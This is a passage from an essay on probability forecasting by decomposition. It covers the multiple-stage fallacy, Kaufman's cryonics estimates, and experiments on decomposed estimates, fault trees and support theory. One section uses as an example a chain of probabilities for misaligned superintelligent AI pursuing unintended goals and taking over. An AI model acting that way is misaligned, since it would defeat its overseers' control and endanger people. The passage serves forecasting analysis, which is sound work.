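Multiplying the stages gives only the probability that the outcome happens through all of them. Suppose the outcome has a 5% chance of happening even if at least one stage fails. A product of 30% then rises only slightly, to a total of 33.5%, but a product of 2% rises to 6.9%, more than three times as high. Searching carefully for other routes therefore matters most when the product is small.

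Silver's forecast is a doubtful example of this error. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. But if a big enough win in one stage makes the next a formality, the next stage needs a conditional probability close to 100%, so the mistake looks more like a failure to condition. Yudkowsky originally wrote, in a passage Kaufman quotes, that missing routes didn't appear to have played a critical role in Silver's prediction. AronT thinks that critics generally exaggerate the importance of missing routes, because for many questions the outcome is unlikely unless most of the listed stages happen.

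### Replies in defence of stages

Yudkowsky concluded that reasoning in stages is "a doomed methodology" and that people should not try it. The three errors he identified don't justify going that far. The chain rule is a theorem, so if every stage is necessary and the forecaster's conditional probabilities match her beliefs, their product is her probability of the outcome, however many stages she lists. The mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and estimating conditional probabilities without fully assuming that the earlier stages happened. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is unfortunate because it suggests that the mistake is the number of stages.

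Kaufman had a personal reason to reply because Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman asked whether he should pay about $300 a year for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for certain revival, so he wanted at least a 1 in 33 chance of success. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from a hospital refusing access to the body to nobody caring enough to revive him. His numbers gave a 0.2% chance of success, according to *Plastination versus Cryonics*.

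In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he replied that he had made his probabilities conditional on the earlier stages. He had noted in a footnote to the original list that the entry for his cryonics company going out of business covered only cases where society had not already collapsed. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages fully, but said he had tried. For example, he gave a low probability to the risk that running a simulated person would cost too much, because any society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. The main alternative route was to revive the body itself, which he put below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before doing the sum.

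Kaufman conceded part of the criticism about moderate numbers. His first list had four separate entries for "other", which together implied a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't thought of. Four entries of about 29% each would give that total. None of them looks absurd alone, but few people would accept the total if they saw it. He corrected this in a later version.

His reply answers the accusation of carelessness fairly well, though it can't show that 0.2% was close to the truth, since nobody will know for a very long time whether cryonics works. He also argued that estimating in stages is a good method generally, because it guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than similar plans have gone. He added that businesses use it all the time for conversion funnels, in which they estimate what share of people will complete each step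 towards a purchase. He says that this works much better than guessing the overall rate, but he gives no figures. The comparison also makes his cryonics estimate look better supported than it is. A company can count the customers who reached each step and the share who went on, so its rates are automatically conditional and based on data. There is no such data on how often a future society would decline to revive the people it had scanned.

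The same argument has since come up over AI. In a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near-disaster prompts people to shut the AI down, and 80% that it can then take over. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each number on the earlier ones.

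Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so doesn't remove the danger. If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, which should make us less hopeful about other methods. For illustration, raising the 30% for those methods to 50%, and the 40% for the missing shutdown to 60%, would increase the result from 2.6% to 6.5%. But a visible failure might also frighten people into working harder on the problem, which would lower the numbers. Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, including people misusing an obedient AI. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that risk separately at 8%, so a reader who took the 2.6% as his figure for every kind of AI catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of about four.

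### The mirror error

Harms illustrated the danger of moderate numbers with an example in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of survival in that year at 99%. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance of extinction over the century. But a world that had already survived through 2092 would presumably be much safer.

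An argument from alternative routes can overstate the chance of an outcome when people are reluctant to give very low probabilities. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give the outcome an 18% chance. At 5% each, they give it a 40% chance. Most people have no strong sense of the difference between 2% and 5% for an event they have never seen. Someone who wants a high answer can also keep adding routes. A writer who says only that there are many ways for something to happen can make it seem likely without stating any numbers.

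The 40% estimate is too high if the routes share a cause, as in the software example. For example, each route might have a 10% chance of success in one kind of world and none in another, with the two worlds equally likely. Each route's overall chance would still be 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 33%. Ignoring a shared cause like this therefore makes the estimate too low for a chain of stages and too high for a list of alternative routes.

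A forecaster can often choose the direction of the bias, since any event can be described as either happening or failing to happen. Yudkowsky made this point about cryonics in a comment on Kaufman's 2012 post, calling the long list of failures a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two categories and dividing the paths to success more finely. Another commenter replied that it would be better to unpack both sides than neither. Experiments described in a later section have found that this kind of unpacking does change people's probability judgments.

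### How much depends on the list

A careful forecaster can reduce some of these errors. She can write "given that everything above has happened" beside each stage, as Kaufman did. She can also ask how the outcome might occur without each stage, and add a term for routes she hasn't thought of. If she suspects that the stages share a cause, she can estimate the probabilities separately for each kind of world, as in the software example. This is easier than imagining five surprises in a row.

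Her dependence on the list is harder to remove, because she has no independent way of knowing how finely to divide the question. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* shows how much small differences matter. Six people answered the same 24 questions about what could go wrong, after Kaufman had explained how to condition their answers. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% to about 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain, with estimates of failure from 0% to 95%. That question accounts for a factor of 20 between the most and least optimistic person. The other 23 questions account for a factor of almost 50, but this requires the optimist's chances of success on them to be only about 18% higher on average than the pessimist's (94% rather than 80%, for example), a difference that neither could easily defend.

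People who draw up their own lists disagree just as widely. *Plastination versus Cryonics* collects published estimates ranging from 0.2% to over 85%, though some are for different versions of the question. The lists don't explain all of this spread, because the people who wrote them also held different beliefs about biology and technology. Direct forecasts are not obviously steadier. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports a combined forecast of 5.8% from 436 people on the website Metaculus, down from around 30% in 2021.

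A forecaster can at least measure how much the list affects her answer. If her beliefs were consistent, every correct way of dividing the question would give the same total. To test this, she can merge several stages into one and estimate that directly, or list the ways the opposite outcome could happen, and compare the results. Better still, somebody who expects a different answer can write a second list for her to fill in. If she gets 3% from her own list and 20% from the other, she should publish both until she can explain which of her estimates changed and why.

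## Experiments on estimating quantities and their uncertainty

Psychologists can test whether splitting a question improves the answer without waiting decades for an outcome. They can ask people to estimate something that has already been counted, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and check the estimates against an almanac. They usually assign people at random to answer directly or in parts, so that the two groups differ only in the method they use.

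### From Polaroid film to magazine sales

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested 151 students at the Wharton School. Two of the researchers and another professor broke five questions into parts without knowing the true answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, students estimated six numbers: the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families that had a Polaroid, the packs each owner used, and the share of the film that was colour.

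The students took the test in three groups, some with cash prizes and some without, which allowed 13 comparisons between direct and decomposed estimates. The decomposed estimates had a smaller median error in 11 comparisons, the same median error in one, and a very slightly larger one in the other. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. The prizes made no clear difference.

Decomposition helped most on the questions that students found hardest. Direct and decomposed estimates of the number of American families, which most people could guess well, both had an error ratio of about 1.3. For the weight of tobacco produced in a year, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones, even though the decomposed version required fourteen guesses.

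The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent to a radio station to win a rock concert for their school. The median direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another. Decomposition reduced these errors to factors of 148 and 185, but the estimates were still useless. One of the four parts was the number of cards that the average participant wrote, which was probably almost as hard to guess as the total. The correct answer was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that the original article had misprinted it as 66.5 billion, more than 300 cards for every person in the United States, and that other papers had repeated the figure without questioning it.

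The exact size of these gains is unreliable because each median came from only about 25 students. For example, the direct error ratio for tobacco was 103 in one group, 18 in another and 9 in the third.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988 with 16 problems, and also found that decomposition improved accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed it to find out where the improvement came from. On six problems with answers of more than seven digits and wide disagreement among the estimators, the typical error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0. On five problems with smaller answers and close agreement, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3. (The other five problems fitted neither description.)

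These ratios come from each group's average answer, so guesses that were too high would have offset guesses that were too low. The direct guessers' average was still wrong by a factor of 99, so they mostly erred in the same direction, and asking more people would not have fixed the error.

### The 1994 experiment

To test the pattern on new problems, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems. They report collecting 1,078 estimates, but the sample sizes listed with the results add up to 986. They predicted that decomposition would help when the answer was both uncertain and very large, which they now defined as seven digits or more. They did not predict which method would be more accurate for small numbers.

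The table gives the average error ratio for each problem. The averages are geometric means, which stop a few wild answers from dominating.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
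| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition gave more accurate estimates on five of the six problems with large answers and less accurate ones on three of the four with small answers. Only the improvements for area, accidents and wheat and the loss of accuracy for Argentine immigrants are statistically significant on their own, so some of the other results could easily be chance. The overall pattern is significant for both kinds of problem, though MacGregor and Armstrong warn that their tests overstate the significance because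 the same people answered several questions.

They describe the gain from decomposition on large numbers as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is misleading. They subtracted one error ratio from the other for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78. A difference of 20 can mean that the error was halved (from 40 to 20) or removed (from 21 to 1). If we divide the ratios instead, the typical improvement on large numbers is about 3.4 times, and the typical loss on small numbers, which they give as 458%, is a factor of about 1.4.

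### Auto accidents and Argentine immigrants

The people who estimated the number of auto accidents directly agreed with each other fairly well but were badly wrong. The true answer was 24.1 million, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, so at least three-quarters of them were too low by a factor of 16 or more. The decomposed estimates were more spread out, but their middle half, from about 1.2 million to 63 million, included the true answer.

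The published error ratio of 1.86 for these decomposed estimates is hard to reconcile with their spread. A quarter of them were at least 20 times too low and another quarter were at least 2.6 times too high, which implies an average error ratio of at least about 2.7. One of the figures may be a misprint, or 1.86 may be the error in the group's average answer. Either way, the ranges show a large improvement.

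Direct guesses were much better for the number of Argentine immigrants. The true answer was 2,800, and the middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000. When people estimated the parts, the middle half ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

The failure is consistent with MacGregor and Armstrong's own conditions for decomposition. The parts were no easier to estimate than the total, and their errors were not independent, so multiplying the parts compounded the errors. The researchers were surprised that the median estimate of one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of almost 2. But the estimate of the total was wrong by a factor of 47, so giving people the correct population would still have left a large error.

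A forecaster needs to know before seeing the answer whether her question is more like the one about accidents or the one about immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking people how much they know about the quantity and, if they are uncertain, having about 20 people estimate it in a trial. If the higher guesses have seven or more digits, the forecaster should compare how widely people disagree when they estimate directly and when they break the question into parts. If the direct estimates agree more closely, she should answer directly.

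This procedure would have rejected decomposition for auto accidents, the problem where decomposition helped most, because the direct guesses were closer together. People's guesses can be close together even when they all share the same error. The procedure picks the better method for the other five large quantities, so it is a reasonable screen, but it can miss the cases where decomposition would help most.

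### Does splitting improve stated uncertainty?

A forecast usually needs a range as well as a best guess. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely each of their answers was to be within 10% of the truth. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. People who used decomposition expected 32.6% to be that close, and 9.0% were. The gap between confidence and performance was smaller with decomposition (23.6 percentage points rather than 28.0), entirely because people were less confident. Decomposition mainly prevented enormous errors and did not make people more likely to get close to the right answer.

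Henrion, Fischer and Mullin tested stated uncertainty more thoroughly in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). They asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. One point, for example, was a value that the person thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some people judged the quantity directly, some judged parts that the researchers had chosen, and others chose their own parts and how to combine them.

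Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of people's medians or the calibration of their distributions, but decomposition did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and many true values lay above the 99th percentile of people's distributions. Decomposed estimates tended to be too high, and many true values fell below the 1st percentile.

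The ranges in the 1994 experiment show a similar switch from low estimates to high ones. At least three-quarters of the direct estimates were too low for four of the ten quantities (the coin, the area of the United States, accidents and trousers), and no quantity had that large a share too high. With decomposition, at least three-quarters of the estimates were too high for athletic shoes and Argentine immigrants, and no quantity had that large a share too low. So a forecaster who has already split the question may overcorrect if she also adjusts for a tendency to guess low.

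According to MacGregor and Armstrong, however, another 1993 study, by Hora, Dodd and Hora, found decomposed estimates more accurate than direct ones for three quantities with answers of at least eight digits, such as the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii. MacGregor and Armstrong take this as support for their view that decomposition helps with very large numbers.

Decomposition produced no significant gain for Henrion and colleagues, even though conditions seem to have favoured it. Their direct estimators often guessed far too low, as people tend to do with large, unfamiliar numbers, so there should have been errors for decomposition to correct. Their subjects also said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and the researchers supplied the US population instead of making people guess it. This counts against the idea that the two studies disagree because many of Henrion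 and colleagues' quantities were small or familiar. The other study's result rests on only three quantities, so the choice of questions could account for the whole difference. The disagreement remains unexplained, and settling it would require giving the same people both sets of questions.

### Averaging with a first guess

If direct estimates tend to be too low and decomposed estimates too high, a forecaster might do better by averaging them. Suppose the true value is 1 million and she estimates 250,000 directly and 4 million from the parts. The geometric mean of her two estimates is 1 million. People seem to do something like this without being told to. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 study in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods generally settled on a final answer between the two results.

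Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) used a different kind of splitting in an experiment on averaging, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*. They had 285 people recruited online estimate five properties, such as lifespan and brain weight, for each of ten animals. Everyone then estimated the same quantities again. One randomly chosen group was told to think of two similar animals they knew well, estimate the property for those, and use those estimates to revise their answer. A second group was told to assume that their first answer was wrong and think of reasons why. A control group simply answered again. Half of each group could see their first answers.

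Averaging the first and second answers reduced the error by 2.6% for people who used similar animals and could see their first answers, and by 3.9% for those who couldn't. This was a significantly larger reduction than in the control group, but not significantly larger than in the group told to assume they were wrong. Among people who used similar animals, 60% had a median error reduction of exactly zero.

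Even these small average reductions depend on participants with extreme results. When Gomilsek and colleagues left out the top and bottom fifth of participants when averaging, the reductions fell to 0.3% and 1.0%, slightly below those for the people told to assume they were wrong. The researchers did not preregister the study, so they had not committed in advance to one way of calculating the average. They also discarded every estimate of body weight because of a software error.

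The ranges were far too narrow whichever strategy people used. They were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time but did so only 30 to 35% of the time. Using similar animals raised that share by less than two percentage points. When asked afterwards what share of their ranges contained the true value, people guessed about 62% on average, so they knew they had been overconfident but underestimated by how much.

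This experiment provides little evidence about multiplying parts. Gomilsek and colleagues use the label "Fermian" for strategies that include adding and multiplying components, but they tested only comparison with similar cases. An AI forecaster would be doing something closer to what they tested if she estimated how fast firms will adopt AI agents by recalling how fast they adopted two earlier technologies. She might gain more by averaging her first estimate with a colleague's than with her own second estimate. In the groups that used similar animals, averaging someone's first answer with another person's was more accurate about 49% of the time, while averaging it with their own second answer was more accurate about 43% of the time.

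### When people choose their own parts

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the parts. A forecaster working on a new question has to choose her own, and she may choose badly. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people break down two problems themselves and another 11 use ready-made breakdowns. The people who made their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant, as expected with so few people. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the two approaches, and neither beat direct estimation.

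People can learn to break an estimate into parts. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to build their own calculations for checking an answer someone else had given them. The calculations were generally complete and useful, but wrong beliefs about the facts used in them could seriously bias the results.

The newest evidence comes from groups. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, asked people in Argentina to agree on answers to estimation questions in online chatrooms, in groups of four. In a first study of 500 people, who received no advice on method, the groups that relied more on breaking the question down made smaller errors. The correlation was weak (−0.20) and could have had other causes.

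The researchers therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 60 groups. They told half to break each question into smaller estimates and the other half to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that broke the questions down made modestly smaller errors. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.61 standard deviations.

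Missing and excluded results may also have skewed the comparison. The researchers analysed the style of 90 conversations from groups told to decompose and 89 from the others, but their accuracy results cover only 60 and 69 of these, respectively. Some groups may not have agreed on an answer. The researchers also excluded estimates far from the median. If decomposition produced more of these, excluding them would make it look better than it was. A test needs to include such estimates to detect whether a method that usually helps occasionally gives an absurd answer.

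In a third study, also preregistered, 160 people were all told to decompose, with half working in groups and half alone. Those who had worked in groups gave more accurate individual answers afterwards. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that group members correct each other's intermediate guesses, and they found more phrases such as "too much" and "too little" in the group conversations than in the notes of people working alone. That analysis was exploratory, but the explanation is plausible because people can correct an intermediate figure, such as the number of steps per floor, more easily than a total.

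The people working alone also improved more on the questions they decomposed than on the others, but they spent extra time on those questions. No group in the study spent the same time thinking alone without decomposing, so the study can't show how much of their improvement came from decomposition.

### From almanacs to forecasts

Many of the people in these experiments were students, and all were answering general-knowledge questions, so their direct guesses left a lot of room for improvement. An expert who already knows roughly how many chips a company buys each year will not be wrong by a factor of 90, so she has less to gain from decomposition. But experts may also know more about the parts, which would make decomposition more useful to them. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

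The bigger difference is that the experiments used quantities someone had already counted. A person who can't say how much Polaroid film Americans used may still know the population and have a fair idea of how many families own a camera. A forecaster estimating how many AI agents firms will use in 2035 has similar knowledge of some parts, such as the number of firms today. But nobody knows how reliable the agents will be by then, and estimating reliability separately doesn't make it any better known. Reliability may well be the part that matters most, like the number of postcards each student wrote.

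The benefit of decomposition also depends on the kind of quantity being estimated. Total computing power in 2035 is a huge number that few people can judge directly, so it resembles the problems on which decomposition did well. Dates don't resemble those problems, because direct guesses can be wrong by decades and still have a low error ratio. Someone who says that a milestone is 10 years away when it is really 30 years away has an error ratio of 3, and the experiments found little benefit when direct guesses were already that close. The number of digits is only a rough guide to whether decomposition will help, since 10 years is also about 315 million seconds, and nobody would forecast better by switching units. The benefit seems to depend on whether people have a feel for the quantity in the units they normally use. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and raise different problems, which experiments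 on yes-or-no events address directly.

A few studies have tested decomposition on actual forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues cite 1972 work by Hillel Einhorn in which decomposed judgments predicted the survival of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than overall judgments did. The 2006 review quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* describes an experiment by Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson on data series disturbed by several special events at once. People forecast more accurately when they estimated the effect of each event separately than when they estimated the combined effect. A company could use the same approach to forecast sales in a month with both a price cut and a public holiday, because it can look up sales from earlier months that had one or the other. Forecasters of fully automated AI research don't have a comparable record to consult.

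## Experiments on judging probabilities

Two experiments that compared decomposed probabilities with direct ones reached different results. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real events, some simple and some compound, meaning that several things all had to happen. People gave direct probabilities for both kinds. For the compound events, they also gave unconditional and conditional probabilities for the parts, which the researchers combined into a second forecast. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

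In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested a different form of decomposition on graduate business students, using 32 general-knowledge questions. To take an invented example, someone judging whether one city is larger than another might first estimate the chance that the first city is a capital, then the chance that it is larger if it is a capital and the chance that it is larger if it isn't. The researchers combined such answers mathematically and compared the results with direct answers. They gave the questionnaire more than once to see how much the answers changed, and measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, the family that includes the Brier score. The decomposed answers were more stable and more accurate than the direct ones.

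### Why the results might differ

The simplest explanation is that direct forecasts in the first experiment left little for decomposition to correct. When people forecast compound events directly, they did about as well as they did on simple ones, which Wright and colleagues took as evidence against the "divide-and-conquer" rationale. With only 36 people, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

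Kleinmuntz and colleagues averaged estimates, which partly cancels independent random errors, as in the model of Ravinder and colleagues. Multiplying estimates often doesn't reduce error in this way. For example, if a forecaster gives 70% to one event and 70% to a second event given the first, and each estimate varies by 10 percentage points from one occasion to the next, their product also varies by about 10 points.

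Averaging also makes answers less extreme, and Kleinmuntz and colleagues think this was part of the benefit. People are usually overconfident on general-knowledge questions. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which 42 people stated the odds that their answers were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 80% of the time. Someone who says 99% but is right 80% of the time will get an average Brier score of about 0.20, and saying 90% instead would improve it to 0.17.

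A forecaster could get that part of the benefit without splitting the question, by moving her most confident answers towards 50%. She also shouldn't expect it from a chain of conditions, because each new stage moves the product closer to zero, whereas the average of two conditional probabilities always lies between them.

The two experiments also differed in their questions and in how they measured performance, so comparing them can't show which of these explanations matters most. To find out, researchers would have to test both forms of decomposition on the same people and events.

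### The errors that splitting should correct

In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. If a product launch depends on eight suppliers, each with an independent 95% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all eight do is only 66%, and the chance that at least one is late is 34%. Someone who starts from 95% and lowers it a little will overestimate the chance of an on-time launch, an error that multiplying the eight probabilities avoids.

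People can also break the rules of probability. Under the conjunction rule, A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because every case of both is also a case of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) argue in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge probability with rules of thumb that don't follow this rule. One is to ask how representative an event seems, and a conjunction can seem more representative than one of its parts.

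In an invented example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that a government will order an AI company to stop training a model by the end of 2030. Asked about a serious AI accident followed by such an order, she might say 8%, because an accident would be a reason for the order. If she instead estimates a 20% chance of the accident and a 30% chance of the order given the accident, she gets 6%. That is still higher than the 5% she gave for an order with or without an accident, so she knows that at least one of her numbers must change.

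The equivalent error with alternatives is to rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, describe a 1999 experiment about Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious, single woman. People rated her as more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor", presumably because she doesn't sound like a realtor. Estimating the probability of each occupation separately and adding the two would rule out this mistake.

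Probabilities that obey these rules are called coherent. Decomposition makes forecasts more coherent, but this may not make them more accurate. Wright and colleagues found that coherence and accuracy were not closely related, though they had expected them to be. Multiplying two probabilities that are much too high gives a coherent forecast that is also too high. Someone who commits the multiple-stage fallacy, by failing to condition the later stages on the earlier ones, may replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

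### What a list leaves out

A forecaster needs a list of the parts before she can estimate them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

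Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the whole share of those branches into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results:

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted |
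|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the first shortened tree moved only 16% of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had no new information about batteries.

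Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive as the students. This seems too harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, about two and a half times as much as students who saw the same tree. The exact figure means little because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

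Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. They found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes made the estimates worse. If that is right, warning people that a list is incomplete won't help much, because they still need to think of the missing items.

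The last column of the table gives the answers of other people who saw all the branches, not data from repair records, so the experiment doesn't show that the full tree gave accurate answers. The students may have overestimated the probability of an ignition fault because it was on the list. We can only conclude that the same people would probably have given different answers if they had seen a different list.

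In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI disaster by adding up the ways it could happen risks a similar error. If they forget some of those ways, they will probably leave too little probability for "other", and their total will be too low.

### Naming the possibilities

*Support theory*, a psychological account of probability judgment, offers a general explanation of why lists matter. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ rather than an alternative $A$ is

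$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where $s$ is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The theory's main assumption is that support stays the same or grows when someone "unpacks" a description into its parts:

$$s(H) \le s(H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } H_n)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the support is 40 for $H$ and 60 for $A$, so the probability of $H$ is 40%. If unpacking $H$ raises its support to 60, its probability rises to 50%. If we instead unpack only $A$, raising its support to 90, the probability of $H$ falls to 31%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects.

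In a 1997 experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky, one group judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which is the same thing, and gave a higher median probability. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain that the first group may not have thought of a hung jury.

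But unpacking doesn't always raise the probability people give. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States on short descriptions. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets". Others saw the same question with either a fitting example added ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an odd one ("horses or some other types of pets").

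Across all the descriptions, students gave an average probability of 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a fitting example, and 44.6% with an odd one. Other students first memorised a list of words that included the odd examples, then answered the question without an example. Their average was 55.0%, so having the odd examples in mind made little difference unless they were part of the question. The analysis covered only seven descriptions, so the size of the drop may depend on the ones the researchers chose.

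Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples had no effect on people's probability estimates, while naming atypical ones lowered them. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The proposed explanation is that people who hear "a disease" already think of the common fatal ones, but think about less common diseases instead when the question names them.

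In four experiments with 1,115 people, *Diversity Effects* found that people judged an event more likely when the examples given were varied (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, for a trip to a European city) than when they were similar (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague). The paper suggests that varied examples bring more of the category to mind. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway. They think the longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

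No single correction can undo all these effects, because a forecaster often can't tell in advance whether a list will raise or lower her estimate. Support theory's original prediction seems most reliable when the list includes something important that people would otherwise forget, such as the hung jury.

### More routes from the same evidence

In most of these experiments, people read the list and gave one probability for the whole. A forecaster using alternative routes instead calculates the total from separate probabilities. An odd example can lower a single overall judgment, but adding a route can't lower the calculated total unless she also lowers another probability.

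Take the earlier question about a government ordering an AI company to stop training a model by the end of 2030. All the numbers here are invented, and the routes are independent. The forecaster first lists a serious accident (6%), a court ruling (4%) and any other reason (3%). The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.94 \times 0.96 \times 0.97 = 12.5\%$$

A colleague then asks her to be more specific about the "other" reasons. She names a national security dispute, public protest and an agreement with another country, gives each of them 3%, and leaves 2% for anything else. Her total is now

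$$1 - 0.94 \times 0.96 \times 0.97^3 \times 0.98 = 19.3\%$$

She has learned nothing about governments or AI companies between the two calculations. The new routes were already part of "any other reason", to which she had given 3% in total. Those routes and the 2% for anything else now add up to almost 11%.

The second total may be justified. If she hadn't thought of an international agreement when she wrote 3%, the longer list reminded her of a real possibility, and she was right to raise her estimate. But she may have written 3% beside each new route only because it looked like a suitably small number. To check, she can return to the first list and ask whether 11% for "any other reason" seems right. If it doesn't, she should lower the probabilities of the separate routes until their total does.

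She can also list reasons no government would give such an order, including fear of falling behind other countries, companies pausing on their own, or courts blocking the attempt. Support theory predicts this would lower her estimate. If it falls from 19% to 10%, she has learned how much her forecast depends on which side she described in detail.

Even when the possibilities exclude each other and cover every case, people's separate estimates often add up to more than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also report conditions in which the estimates add up to less than 100%. A forecaster can rescale her numbers so that they add up to 100%, but that won't show her which were wrong.

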